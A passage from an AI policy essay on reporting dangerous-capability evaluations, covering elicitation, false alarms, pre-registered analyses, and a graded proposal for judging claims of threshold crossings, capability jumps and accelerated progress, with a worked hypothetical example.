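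In April 2026, Anthropic also clarified that its "two years into one" threshold meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The fourfold productivity gain that staff estimated for Mythos Preview would have crossed a threshold of doubled productivity.

A reporting duty that begins at public release may also come too late. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from an AI policy think tank, notes that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public announcement. It adds that the EU code and laws in California and New York require reports on the risks of internal use. Alternative analyses would be useful in those reports too.

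### Objections and replies

A long list of results may make a warning easy to miss. Suppose that a cyberattack does harm only if it succeeds completely, and that the completion rate jumps from 0% to 80% while nine partial-credit scores rise gradually. A reader who counts results will see nine that are reassuring and one that is alarming. Analysts can avoid this problem by choosing the main measure to fit the threat, reporting it first, and letting other results add to the concern but never cancel it. This rule will cause more false alarms. If five independent variations of the analysis each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 23%, though it will usually be lower if the variations share data. An alarm from a variation should therefore lead to further testing, not automatically delay a release.

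False alarms and missed dangers also have different costs. If missing a danger costs M and a false alarm costs F, precautions are worthwhile when the probability of danger is above

F/(F + M)

If missing a dangerous ability does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is about a 5% chance that the ability is real. A regulator could then be right to act on an ability that most analyses do not show. Requiring many analyses might do harm if people treated the majority result as the verdict. But a published range also shows the worst plausible case. The EU code already requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the assessment, and the range would help a developer set one. When judging an advertised breakthrough, caution means using the low end of the range instead.

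The choice of tasks may matter more than the analysis, and so may elicitation, the effort put into drawing out a model's abilities. METR reached this conclusion about tasks, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* cites studies in which changing only the names in arithmetic problems shifted scores drastically. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that a single elicitation technique, such as training a model to use tools, can raise its score to that of a much larger model. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as taking the best of several attempts.

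The EU code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares that standard with what eight developers had reported. If time is short, better elicitation should come before a large multiverse analysis. A few calculations on stored outputs are still worth doing because they take little time.

Unequal elicitation can also produce an apparent jump. Suppose last year's model scored 20% with last year's software, and the new model scores 45% with better software. If the old model scores 35% when the developer reruns it with the new software, only 10 of the 25 points come from the new model. Anyone claiming a jump should have to rerun the old model this way, even though it costs more than a re-analysis.

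Secrecy is a harder problem, because developers can't publish test questions about making weapons. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and printing its statement in the report. Some evaluators also publish their own reports, as SecureBio did for its tests of GPT-5.5. In many cases a developer could publish a table of passes and failures with anonymous question numbers. This would let outsiders recalculate averages, pass marks and margins of error while revealing little about the questions.

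Such a table would not show whether the grading was right. The EU code's random samples help with this, but five are too few to measure an error rate. If 10% of answers were wrongly graded, five samples would include a wrongly graded answer only 41% of the time, compared with more than 99% for fifty. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should when a decision depends on the score.

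Finally, a developer that chooses the list of analyses can fill it with near-duplicates that all agree. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, makes a related point about risk reports, which it considers valuable for transparency but still largely dependent on self-reporting. A standard list, fixed before the results are in, would make such padding harder. Letting an outside reviewer add an analysis would also help, because reviewers have less reason than the developer to prefer a particular answer. Anthropic's reviewers already comment on analytical rigour, and since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request a review.

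### Alternatives to a multiverse

Several simpler measures solve part of the problem.

| Measure | Problem it solves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Metric and pass mark fixed in advance | Choosing the analysis after seeing the results | Whether another reasonable choice would change the answer |
| Forecast registered before training | Not knowing whether the gain was predictable | Whether the gain was sharp |
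| Error bars | Luck in the questions and attempts | The effect of the metric, tasks and models chosen |
| Item-level results | Outsiders' inability to try other analyses | The quality of the tasks, grading and elicitation |
| One main analysis with a few stated variations | Hidden dependence on choices known to matter | Choices that nobody thought to vary |

Fixing the metric in advance takes little effort and is worth doing, but readers still see only one of the possible results, as Bell and Kampman (2021) point out in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*. Tests fixed in advance can also miss new dangers, which is one reason Anthropic stopped relying on them in 2024. Relying on judgement has drawbacks too, and the company said in February 2026 that ruling out its AI research threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like. A sensible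 compromise is to register how each known test will count and to label anything added later as exploratory. In an invented example from STREAM, a developer tells the British and American AI institutes beforehand that any three of five listed results would raise the model's risk level.

Registered forecasts are the only measure in the table that directly tests unpredictability, the more serious problem for safety planning. The EU code asks developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. These estimates are useful for planning, but they do not show whether a particular score was a surprise. To show that, a developer would have to predict the score on a named test before training, with an interval that should contain the result 80% of the time. A single miss would mean little, because accurate intervals miss one time in five.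 At least ten misses in 20 independent forecasts would be strong evidence that the intervals were inaccurate, since accurate ones would miss that often only about 0.3% of the time.

Requiring one main analysis with a few variations probably gives the most benefit for the effort. It puts the measure that fits the threat first and is short enough for a busy official to read. Every result should have error bars, and item-level results would let a reviewer check whether the developer left out an important variation.

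### A graded proposal

The amount of evidence required could depend on the type of claim. For every claim, the developer would say whether the claim is of a jump, a kink or a crossing, and give one main analysis with a margin of error. Further requirements would be lightest for a crossing and heaviest for a kink.

- **Crossing:** The developer states who set the pass mark, when and why, and how far the score is from it. It gives both the average and the best of several attempts. It doesn't need to try other scales, because rescaling cannot move a crossing.
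- **Jump:** The developer tests the old and new models with the same prompts and tools, adds a score that gives partial credit, and tests at least one model or checkpoint between the two.
- **Kink:** The developer shows at least three models on each side of the break. It reports the slope ratio for every reasonable breakpoint, without the newest model, and on a scale that uses only tests taken by models from both periods.

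If a safety decision depends on the claim, the developer would also choose the main analysis and its variations before seeing the results. An outside reviewer would receive the item-level results and could add at least one variation. For other claims, the main analysis and its margin of error would be enough.

The table applies the proposal to a hypothetical model. The developer set a pass mark of 50%, then ran the model once on each of 200 cyber tasks. It also calculated a composite index.

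| Claim | Main result | Variations | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing: the model completes more than half the tasks | 56% (95% interval: 49% to 63%) | Best of five attempts: 71% | Probably above the mark; treat it as crossed |
| Jump: the ability arrived with this model | Up from 20% to 56% | Old model with the new tools: 31%. Checkpoint in between: 44%. Average share of steps completed by the old model, checkpoint and new model: 61%, 68% and 75% | A large gain, but no jump |
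| Kink: the pace of progress has doubled | Slope ratio of 1.9 | Two other breakpoints: 1.4 and 2.3. Without the newest model: 1.2. Shared tests only: 1.5 | Progress has probably sped up, but the evidence does not show a doubling |

The apparent jump of 36 points shrinks to 25 once the old model has the same tools, and adding the checkpoint between the two models splits that gain into steps of 13 and 12 points. The total gain is still far too large to be luck, since the margin of error is about 9 points. But the checkpoint is a half-trained model, which is an imperfect stand-in for a smaller one, so someone claiming a sudden jump could reasonably dispute the verdict by testing another model in between.

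For the three claims, the developer would need to report only ten numbers beyond the main results. Most of the extra work comes from three sets of new runs: the additional attempts, the old model with new tools, and the checkpoint. The developer can calculate the remaining numbers from stored results. STREAM could include the proposal as a criterion on alternative analyses, beside the one on alternative testing conditions. In the EU, it would fit most simply under the existing duty to describe how evaluations were scored.

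A model that completes 56% of the attacks is equally dangerous whether it got there steadily or all at once, so its safeguards should depend on whether it has crossed the threshold. Whether analysts find a jump does affect plans for the next model. If the ability has grown in steps of about 12 points, evaluators can extend that trend and schedule their next tests before the score gets much higher.
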